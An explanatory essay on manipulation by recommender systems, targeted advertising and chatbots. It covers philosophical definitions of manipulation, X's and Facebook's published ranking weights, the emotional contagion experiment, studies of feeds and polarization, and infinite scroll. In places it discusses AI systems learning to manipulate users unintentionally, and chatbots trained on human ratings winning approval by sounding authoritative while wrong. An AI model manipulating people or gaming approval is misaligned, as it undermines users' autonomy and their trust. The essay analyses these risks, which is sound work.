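# Manipulation by recommender systems, advertising and chatbots as a threat to human autonomy

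## What counts as manipulation and what it is said to threaten

Manipulation is influence on a person's decisions that works by covert or careless means instead of open reasons. The concept has long been studied in ethics, politics and advertising, and over the past decade philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have applied it to software that chooses what people see. Three kinds of software matter most here. A recommender system selects and orders posts, videos, products or other items for each user. A targeted advertising system picks the advertisements each person sees. A chatbot composes replies in conversation using a language model, a system trained to predict text. Critics hold that some of these systems' influence is manipulation and threatens people's autonomy, their capacity to form and act on decisions they can recognise and endorse as their own.

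*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers whether an AI system could come to manipulate its users without its builders intending it. It sets aside propagandists and salespeople who use AI as a tool. How unintended manipulation could arise depends on what each kind of system is built to increase.

### How the systems choose

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers candidate items, gives each a score and puts the highest scores at the top. X, formerly Twitter, describes its For You feed in these terms. Candidates come from accounts the user follows and from a much wider pool, and a model predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one. Engagement means measured activity such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, explained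 the arithmetic of the version that Twitter released in 2023:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has weight 1 and a reply has weight 10. A pleasant post with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.3. An infuriating one with a 5% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.65 and is ranked higher. The score does not reflect whether the user is later glad to have seen the post unless the company adds a term for that. Platforms funded by advertising also earn more when people stay longer.

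Advertising systems run an auction for each space they have to fill. The advertiser chooses an aim and the event it will pay for. According to Meta's *Bidding* page of December 2025, that event may be an impression (one showing of the advertisement), a click or some other action. Meta's *Bidding Overview* says the auction combines the advertiser's bid with the probability of the result the advertiser wants. If the auction simply multiplied the two, a shop bidding $10 for a purchase that this viewer has a 0.5% chance of making would score 5 cents and lose to a rival bidding $4 with a 2% chance, which would score 8 cents. Google considers the maximum bid for a click along with other factors, including the quality of the advertisement and of the page it leads to. In both cases, a prediction about a person's behaviour helps determine what that person sees.

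A chatbot generates its replies instead of ranking existing items. Its language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is, given the conversation so far, selects one, and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probabilities come first from training on a very large body of human writing, including novels whose characters lie, flatter and scheme. Developers then commonly apply reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate sample replies, a second model is trained to predict their ratings, and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more probable. This second stage increases approval, and Carroll and colleagues note that a reply may win approval by sounding authoritative while being wrong. The company that runs the chatbot earns money from subscriptions and, in some products, from advertising, so it has reason to want users to return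 even if it never trained the model on return visits.

### Persuasion, coercion, manipulation and nudging

Suppose Mara wants her brother Jonas to travel to a wedding with her by train, and Jonas is about to book a flight. She might tell him that the train is cheaper, arrives in the middle of town and would give them a day together. This is persuasion, because Jonas knows what she is trying to do and can check her reasons and reject them.

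Mara, who pays half of Jonas's rent, could instead coerce him by threatening to stop paying if he flies. Jonas's judgement is sound when he gives in, because the train is now the only option he can accept. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, observe that persuasion and coercion, though very different morally, are both forthright, since the person being influenced usually knows what is going on.

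Mara's third option is to manipulate him. The crude way is to lie, for example by telling him that the airline has cancelled its flights. Both Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. But Mara could also mislead Jonas, a nervous flyer, without saying anything false. She could bring up the last three air crashes on the evening he means to book, with accurate dates and death tolls, and leave him with the false impression that a flight like his is a serious risk. Carroll and colleagues use the example of true plane crashes to make this point, which matters a good deal for recommender systems because they mostly assert nothing. A feed could show Jonas the same accurate reports because he has watched such videos to the end before, without anyone caring how he gets to the wedding. A fact-check would find no errors in them.

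The line between manipulation and persuasion is blurred. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body may tell smokers nothing new and appeal to their emotions, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Nudging is even harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein gave the name "nudge" to a deliberate change in the setting of a choice that steers people predictably without removing options or altering financial incentives, such as a default on an organ-donor form. Mara would be nudging if she left the laptop open at the railway's booking page. Susser and colleagues count some nudges as manipulative, depending on whether the nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness in people's judgement or helps to correct it. By this test a nutrition label is not manipulative. Putting the salad at eye level in a cafeteria and counting on diners not to notice plausibly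 is, though the benefit may justify it.

Defenders of nudges reply that some item has to be at eye level, and one could similarly say that some post has to come first in a feed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle answers that influence can be unavoidable without every form of it being acceptable. Passengers in a packed subway car cannot avoid bumping into one another, but that does not justify deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the car just before the doors close.

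### Three families of definition

Noggle sorts most philosophical accounts of manipulation into three rough groups. Accounts in the first group hold that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis and an exaggerated idea of subliminal advertising, so defenders usually adopt a looser version, in which manipulation is influence that escapes conscious attention or brings non-rational factors into a person's deliberation. Mara's crash stories fit the looser version because they work through Jonas's fear and leave his estimate of the odds unexamined.

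A second group treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that the situation does not warrant, or too much attention to something of little relevance. The standard example is Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will suspect his wife. On this account, Jonas has been led to give three crashes far more attention than they deserve.

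The remaining group focuses on pressure that falls short of coercion, as when Mara nags, or sulks for a week. The medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version of this view, with the example of a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient could refuse, but would find it awkward. Few who write about pressure think all manipulation works this way.

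Trickery and pressure do not look much alike, so it is reasonable to ask what makes both of them manipulation. Some philosophers just define manipulation as one or the other. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, with clear cases, doubtful cases and no condition that all of them must meet. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, are not troubled by this possibility. They borrow a comparison with mountains, which geologists study even though "mountain" also lacks a strict definition.

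Susser and colleagues, whose definition is the most influential for digital technology, define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in someone's decision-making. Influence is covert if the person is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting the decision. The vulnerabilities may be shared by nearly everyone, such as the tendency to follow the crowd or to judge a price by the first figure mentioned, or they may be personal, such as a particular fear or a shortage of money. Under this definition, an online advertisement that gives a doctor's contact details to visitors of a health website is not manipulation, but it would be if the doctor were a psychiatrist and the advertiser showed it to people it suspected of depression at the hours when they were likely to feel worst.

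Susser and colleagues give three reasons why information technology suits this kind of influence. Constant data collection exposes people's weak points. Apps and websites can change in real time to act on what the data show. And people stop noticing devices and interfaces they are used to. Critics of the covertness condition point out that guilt trips can work even when everyone sees through them, but the condition remains in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), on manipulative tactics in language models, describes manipulation as influence that often operates covertly and hides the influencer's intentions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes it as deliberately circumventing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, which is closer to the idea of bypassing reason.

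The words "intentional" and "deliberately" are hard to apply when software does the choosing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of this problem by placing influence and manipulation among the risks of malicious use, where a person has the intention. That approach doesn't work for a ranking model that nobody told to frighten Jonas.

### The four axes

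Carroll and colleagues describe four axes that a definition of manipulation by AI systems might draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They explain why each is difficult to apply to a machine, and they do not offer a finished definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the penalty, that it receives in training. A recommender system might have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. Analysts have to consider the whole training set-up as well as the formula the system maximises, because a chatbot may have picked up manipulative phrasing by imitating its training text. Researchers use causal diagrams for this, but it is often unclear what the diagrams should contain. Incentives also depend on how far ahead the system optimises. No single video can make anyone addicted,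 but a system that maximises viewing over months could influence users through many small steps. An incentive to manipulate does not prove that manipulation has happened, since the system may have had too little data or training to find the rewarded behaviour. Manipulative output can also occur without an incentive, since an untrained system could in principle produce it by chance.

The intent axis is meant to separate systems that reliably act on an incentive from those that produce the behaviour by accident. Requiring intent seems natural for people. Jongepier and Klenk cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's example of an apology, roughly "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I didn't realise I was doing it", which sounds odd because manipulating seems to be something one means to do. Carroll and colleagues define intent for machines without making claims about a machine's mind or moral status. They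 say a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which requires only that it behave *as if* it were doing so. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, recommended much the same reading to European legislators, under which a manipulative system is one that "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive" to change someone.

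Applying this is harder. Henry Ashton, one of the four authors, proposes conditions drawn from criminal law. On his proposal, a system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. In Jonas's case, the platform had other videos to show, it records what he watches, and the model gets more reward when he watches more. The model even foresees, in a limited sense, that he will watch, since it is built to predict this. But for this to be manipulation, the intended result would have to be that Jonas grows more afraid and therefore watches more next week, and it is far from clear that anything inside the model corresponds to that. Finding out would require access to the model's internals and better methods for reading them.

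One way to test for intent from outside is to change the effect of the system's behaviour and see whether the system adapts. If frightening Jonas no longer kept him watching, and the system replaced the crash videos with something that did, frightening him would look less like an accident. Carroll and colleagues concede that researchers have not agreed on a measure of intent or a threshold for it. They are still reluctant to drop intent as a requirement, because a system that tries random actions while learning would then count as manipulating Jonas after one unlucky experiment.

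Some accounts loosen the requirement of intention instead. Baron thinks a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about the means. Michael Klenk counts influence as manipulation when whoever exerts it disregards whether the method reveals reasons to the other person. This is the "careless" in the definition at the start, and it means the fault can be traced to a designer who took too little care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests replacing intention with foreseeable harm, as in the law of negligence. Jessica Pepp and colleagues, writing in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (edited by Jongepier and Klenk), propose that people might speak as if machines could manipulate even if, literally, they cannot.

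Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Someone who does not know of an influence cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it. But it is hard to say what the person must be unaware of. Most people know that an algorithm orders their feed, few know what it predicts, and even its engineers do not fully understand how it arrives at a score. If the term is read broadly, nearly every AI system is covert. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that if hiding a text's machine origin were enough for manipulation, any undeclared chatbot text would count, however sober its contents. Surveys are of limited help, because respondents may be mistaken about how a system works and tend to say yes when an interviewer suggests that it changed them.

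Carroll and colleagues add that a person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not. This definition of coercion seems too broad. Someone irritated by an advertisement that follows them from site to site is aware of it and has not assented to it, but they can still decline to buy, so they have not been coerced in the usual sense.

Harm may be the hardest axis to assess, although it looks like the easiest. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. Applying this definition to Jonas requires a baseline. His state before he joined the platform won't do, because people change anyway and many changes are welcome; a news feed that left his beliefs untouched would be useless. Another baseline is the person he would have become without the recommender.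 But he might then have had the same posts in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and each gives a different answer. If the feed changed his politics, whether people think it harmed him will depend on their own politics.

Some researchers would settle this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster would then count as manipulative, even though it is useful only because it changes what pupils believe, and a pupil can ask for it.

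### Autonomy and the argument from precaution

Susser and colleagues describe autonomy as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions. Autonomous people can consider their options in the light of their beliefs, desires and commitments, and decide for reasons they recognise and endorse as their own. Philosophers often divide this capacity into a competency condition, being able to think a choice through and act on it, and an authenticity condition, identifying on reflection with the values and desires behind it. People can meet both conditions without being coldly rational or examining every choice, as long as they could reflect and would endorse what they found. They can fail the authenticity condition when a desire conflicts with their second-order preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, a person who wants another hour of videos, but also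 wants not to want it, is moved by a desire they do not endorse.

Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation can lead people towards ends they have not chosen and can make them act for reasons that are not authentically theirs. Because the harm lies in how the decision is made, they count even benevolent manipulation as harmful in one respect. Jonas may enjoy his day on the train, for example, but he is still mistaken about why he is there. They accept that a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm, as when manipulation is the only way to save a life. Other philosophers deny that manipulation always undermines autonomy, and on some accounts of autonomy the damage would be smaller.

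With these terms in place, the case for acting against manipulation by AI systems can be set out in four steps:

1. Recommender systems, targeted advertising and chatbots influence people in manipulative ways.
2. Manipulation undermines people's autonomy.
3. Nobody can at present rule out that such manipulation is widespread, or reliably measure how far it has spread.
4. Therefore precautionary measures, taken before anyone has established the harm with certainty, are warranted.

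This is somewhat bolder than what Carroll and colleagues wrote. They said that we cannot rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people without their designers intending it, and that precaution is "likely warranted". The first step above is the claim that manipulation does occur, which requires actual cases as evidence. It also seems to conflict with the third step, because anyone who stresses how hard manipulation is to measure must explain how they recognised it. The two are compatible if the first is about particular, well-documented cases and the third is about how common such cases are.

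The conclusion also requires a judgment about the downsides of the precautions, since evidence far too weak to justify a ban might still justify an audit. Bengio and colleagues call the general difficulty an "evidence dilemma", because governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Carroll and colleagues had modest measures in mind, such as making systems easier to audit, removing commercial incentives to build manipulative ones and helping users understand how the systems work.

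## Feeds ranked by engagement on Facebook and X

The first step of that argument depends on actual cases. Social media feeds are a good place to start because companies' code and internal documents have become public and researchers have run experiments on real users.

### How a weight moves a post

Suppose the software is ranking two posts for Jonas. One explains how to claim a refund for a delayed train, and the other mocks people who refuse to fly. The table gives invented predictions of what Jonas will do with each post. A click has weight 1 and a share has weight 2.

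| Post | Click | Reply | Share | Score if a reply has weight 1 | Score if a reply has weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund guide | 20% | 1% | 3% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Jeering post | 14% | 6% | 2% | 0.24 | 0.48 |

With a reply weight of 1, the guide scores (1 × 0.20) + (1 × 0.01) + (2 × 0.03) = 0.27 and ranks first. The jeering post overtakes it at any reply weight above 1.6. If the company raises the weight to 5, perhaps because it wants more conversation, the jeering post ranks first by a wide margin, even though neither the posts nor Jonas has changed. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting more jeering, because the formula gives the same credit to a reply that thanks the author as to one that insults them.

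X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"). *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has weight 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and reporting the post minus 234. Each weight is multiplied by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, so the rumour that one report cancels 468 likes is false. Reports are so rare that only a large weight makes them count. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers the score by about as much as a 47% chance of a like raises it.

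X then adjusts the sum. For example, it reduces the score to 75% for posts from accounts the user does not follow, and to 62.5% for a second post by the same author. X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who the user follows and who follow the user back. These figures are from August 2026 and may change. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted of the 2023 version that platforms change their weights often.

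### Facebook rewards conversation

Published weights show what a company rewards, but not how those rewards affect the people who write and read the posts. The best evidence of those effects comes from internal Facebook documents that reached newspapers in 2021.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction between friends and family over passive viewing. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a less publicised motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The company called its new goal "meaningful social interactions" and measured it in points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare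 without text earned five, and a significant comment earned thirty, with multipliers based on how the two people were connected.

The change worked as a business decision. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. However, Facebook's data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects", particularly on political posts and news, and found that publishers and parties were turning towards outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. When Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

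Some of this evidence is weak. The Polish figure is a party's estimate of its own conduct, and BuzzFeed, whose complaint the data scientists cited, was losing traffic and had a motive to blame the algorithm. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades, but the charge in the memos was much narrower than that.

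Facebook's change to the weight of the "angry" emoji is better evidence, because the company looked at the result. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that from 2017 each reaction emoji counted as much as five likes, although Facebook told Mashable that reactions counted only "a little more than likes". In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Proposals to lower the angry emoji's weight circulated for more than a year, and in September 2020 Facebook cut it to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before, so the extra weight on anger had not been increasing engagement.

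Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the angry reaction to show that they disliked something. Anyone who took this advice was unknowingly making Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

Nobody at Facebook seems to have set out to make users angry, so its feed ranking was probably not manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires intention. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger on accounts that require only recklessness or carelessness about the means. Staff had warned of side effects, and in April 2020 an employee wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing a proposed fix for posts that spread through long chains of reshares, but would not launch it if it reduced "meaningful social interactions" by much.

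### The emotional contagion experiment

Testing whether a feed changes how its readers feel requires altering feeds at random and comparing the results. Facebook did this for a week in January 2012, in an experiment involving 689,003 people who used the site in English. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the experiment.

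The software labelled a post positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer of the negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out on a given viewing, depending on the user. The posts remained visible on the friends' own pages, and private messages were unaffected. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts chosen without regard to emotion. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what users wrote, which came to about 122 million words in total, emotional or not.

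People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words (by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand) and more negative ones (by 0.04 points). Those who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words (by 0.07 points) and more positive ones (by 0.06 points). In standard deviations (SD), the usual measure of how much people differ from one another, the effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. The experiment had a larger effect on how much people wrote. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote about 3% fewer words than their controls.

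These effects are tiny, and word counts are a crude measure of mood. Someone who writes fewer cheerful words may only be imitating the posts they see, without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues answer that imitation alone would not explain why removing negative posts made people write more positively. They also calculate that even the smallest effect, across all of Facebook in early 2013, would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

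Publication of Facebook's emotional contagion study caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the two main complaints were that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that the study had not gone through meaningful outside ethical review. The paper had described acceptance of the site's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its ethics rules did not apply because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, accepted that a private company was not bound by the federal rules on research, but was concerned that people may not have been able to give informed consent or opt out. Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, apologised. *Facebook legally toys with users' emotions in the name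 of science* (Lorenzetti, 2014) quotes his admission that the benefits "may not have justified all of this anxiety".

The small size of the effect was a poor defence of the experiment because few of the critics' objections depended on it. Someone who is told a lie can resent the attempt to deceive them even if they don't believe it. Much the same goes for people who discover that a company tried, without telling them, to make some of them gloomier. But in this experiment, people deliberately used a feed to alter emotions, with a hypothesis and a control group. It is evidence that changing a feed can alter emotions slightly, but not that a ranking system would learn to do so on its own.

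### Do feeds change political views?

Several large studies suggest that ranking has little effect on political opinions. In a study published in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. According to later researchers, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes and hostility to the other party did not detectably change. A companion study of reshares and work on exposure to like-minded sources also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

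The chronological-feed study is less reassuring than it seems. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that it could not capture how ranking changes what people post. If Polish parties had already turned negative to suit the algorithm, their posts would be just as negative in a chronological feed. Facebook had also set the weight of the angry reaction to zero that September, so the ranked feed in the study was milder, at least in this respect, than the one Facebook's data scientists had complained about.

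A further objection is that switching an algorithm off does not have the opposite effect to switching it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested both changes without the company's help in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had previously used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one.

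Among users who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one made them more engaged and somewhat more conservative on current issues. Of those who switched, 25.2% thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Positive views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points less common among those who switched. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility to the other side did not change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change political attitudes. Most participants had started on the ranked feed, so too small a sample is probably not the reason.

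Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts from news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, while posts from political activists were 27% more common and conservative posts about 20% more common. People newly exposed to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then have appeared in their chronological feeds as well. This could explain the lopsided result, and perhaps the null result at Meta, because switching off an algorithm does not remove the accounts that people have already followed because of it.

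The explanation is plausible but not established. People who make the effort to choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The attitude changes also seem to have come mostly from Republicans and independents. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside expert who studies social media at Sapienza University in Rome, argued that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. In his view, the most engaging political posts on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, and the shift could go the other way on another platform.

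If so, it would be odd to call the shift simply the users' choice, even though nobody intended it and users followed the accounts themselves. They chose from what the ranking showed them and had little means of knowing how that differed from what they would otherwise have seen.

A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, gave 1,256 American users of X a browser extension that reordered their feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working across party lines, and flagged any post with at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts far down some participants'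 feeds and inserting extra ones into others'. The control groups' feeds kept their original order.

The participants then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, though Piccardi and colleagues compare each to about three years of the long-term rise in partisan hostility in the United States. In short surveys placed in the feed, anger also shifted by about 5 points out of 100 in each direction, and sadness by less, but neither change appeared in the survey after the experiment. Roughly three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

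This last finding bears on covertness because most participants could not tell that their feed was different, even though they had consented to the study and installed the software themselves. The experiment does not show that X's own ranking favours hostile posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, and reordering the feed had no measurable effect on how much people used the site.

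Gauthier and colleagues found no change in partisan hostility after seven weeks, while Piccardi and colleagues found a change after one week. The results are compatible because switching to X's ranked feed changes many things, including the amount of entertainment, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' browser extension changed only the posts most likely to stir up hostility. A feed's effect on political feeling seems to depend on what it promotes, and a finding that "the algorithm" has no effect applies only to one platform's algorithm at one time.

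### What people click and what they say they want

Unlike these experiments, an audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues in February 2023 measured whether people wanted the posts that the ranking chose. (Micah Carroll worked on both this study and the paper about manipulation by AI systems.) The researchers recruited 806 users and, for each one, collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read these tweets in random order and reported what emotions each tweet expressed, what emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They also judged whether political tweets were hostile to the other side.

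The ranked tweets expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.47 SD), and the political tweets among them expressed more hostility towards the other side (0.24 SD). The ranked tweets also left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Readers reported more of every emotion measured, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, on the theory that contented users come back.

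Users said they slightly preferred the ranked selection of tweets overall (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so the company was holding users' attention longer with a feed whose political tweets they said they wanted less.

The gap between what users engage with and what they want to see comes closer to manipulation than any other finding on feeds. It resembles a conflict with second-order preferences, as when a user lingers over an infuriating political tweet but would rather not have been shown it. It also fits the idea that ranking exploits weak points in people's judgement, because behaviour such as lingering is often automatic, and a system that learns from it will learn people's reflexes as well as their interests. Users also cannot easily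 see which of their actions brought a given post to the top.

Still, the gap is modest and does not prove manipulation. People may tell a survey that they want calmer politics because it sounds better. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and judging twenty tweets one by one is not much like scrolling past them. A newsagent who sells gossip magazines to slightly embarrassed customers profits from a similar gap, and few people would call that manipulation. The feed is more troubling because its selection of posts is tailored to each user's weaknesses.

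One response is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about twenty. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards their opponents stayed about the same. There may have been few civil posts by opponents to pick, since each person had only about twenty tweets, half of them already selected for engagement.

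*Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that lets people see how it ranks posts and change the ranking. This would address much of the worry that feeds influence people covertly, but users could still ask for a feed that shows bad behavior only by their political opponents.

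## Endless scrolling on TikTok and Instagram

Ranking determines which video Jonas sees next. Most media used to come in portions, which gave people natural points to decide whether to continue. A newspaper ran out, an episode ended, and a web page stopped at a link to page two. TikTok and Instagram have removed most of these stopping points, and in 2026 regulators in Brussels and a jury in Los Angeles found fault with how they did it.

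### How the stopping points disappear

The dispute is mostly about four features. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the last one, so the feed never ends. Autoplay starts each video without a tap, so Jonas now has to act to stop watching, whereas he once had to act to continue. On TikTok he still has to swipe to reach the next video, but swiping takes less time than wondering whether to do it. Notifications reach him after he has stopped. If he puts the phone away at ten and it buzzes at ten past because someone liked his comment, he has to decide again whether to pick it up.

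Personalised recommendations give people fewer occasions to stop scrolling. A dull video is a natural moment to think about going to bed, and good recommendations make dull videos rarer. Suppose one video in 20 bores Jonas enough to make him look up. If each video lasts 30 seconds, he will look up after 10 minutes on average. If better predictions cut the rate to one in 50, he will look up after 25 minutes on average.

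These features are not sinister in themselves. Few readers would want a novel that made them stop and reflect every 20 pages, and autoplay is convenient when people's hands are busy. The features become objectionable if they keep people scrolling for longer than they want to, which researchers can try to measure.

### Do people want to scroll less?

When Mark Zuckerberg testified in Los Angeles, he asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they were not having a good experience, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Economists have given two quite different answers to this defence.

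Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested for lack of self-control in *Digital Addiction* (2022), an experiment with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, but not TikTok. The researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which took effect the next day, and did not pay them to use it.

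People with the tool for setting limits used the tracked apps for 22 minutes a day less than those without it, a difference of about 16%. This suggests that some of them had been scrolling more than they wanted, since someone who already scrolls as much as they want has no reason to set a limit. The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, use was still 19 minutes a day lower, which suggests that scrolling is partly a habit, which weakens when people do less of it.

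To estimate from these results what share of use comes from self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues built a model in which people value scrolling more in the moment than when they plan ahead. When people plan tomorrow's use, they choose the amount *x* that gives them the most benefit, *u*(*x*). The next day, they act as if the benefit were *u*(*x*) + γ*x*, where γ is the extra pull of an hour of scrolling available immediately. The payments help to estimate γ in dollars. If a cost of $2.50 an hour cuts use by 56 minutes and self-imposed limits cut it by 22, then on a crude calculation the pull is worth 22/56 of $2.50, or about $1 an hour. The full model also accounts for habit, since scrolling less today weakens the urge tomorrow. With γ set to zero and time for habits to fade, the model predicts 31% less use, the share that Allcott and colleagues attribute to self-control problems.

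The estimate depends on the assumption that people are better judges of how much they should scroll when they set a limit in advance than when they are scrolling. That seems reasonable, but people sometimes plan to be more virtuous than they really want to be. The participants were also volunteers, and the experiment took place in the spring and summer of 2020, when the pandemic kept many people at home. Even if the estimate is right, more than two-thirds of the use was not due to a lack of self-control.

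The other answer to Zuckerberg is that people stay because everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if other students stayed on. But if the other students left too, the average user would pay $28 to be rid of TikTok and $10 to be rid of Instagram. The researchers told the students that their choices might be carried out, which gave them a reason to answer truthfully.

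This result counts against judging a platform by how many people use it, but it is poor evidence of manipulation. Students who stay on TikTok to avoid missing out have judged their situation correctly. They could stay on an app with page numbers and no autoplay for the same reason.

Neither result shows that users are ill, because economists use "addiction" to mean roughly that using something now makes people want more of it later, whereas clinicians look for symptoms such as withdrawal and damage to the rest of a person's life. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025), Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users and found that 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, while only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. In an experiment, users prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control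 of it and blamed themselves more. Anderson and Wood think "habit" is usually the better word. It also suits the four features, because people act on habits when cued, without deciding to.

### Three cases in Brussels

The Digital Services Act, a European Union law, requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law, and in 2026 it announced three sets of preliminary findings about how feeds keep people using them.

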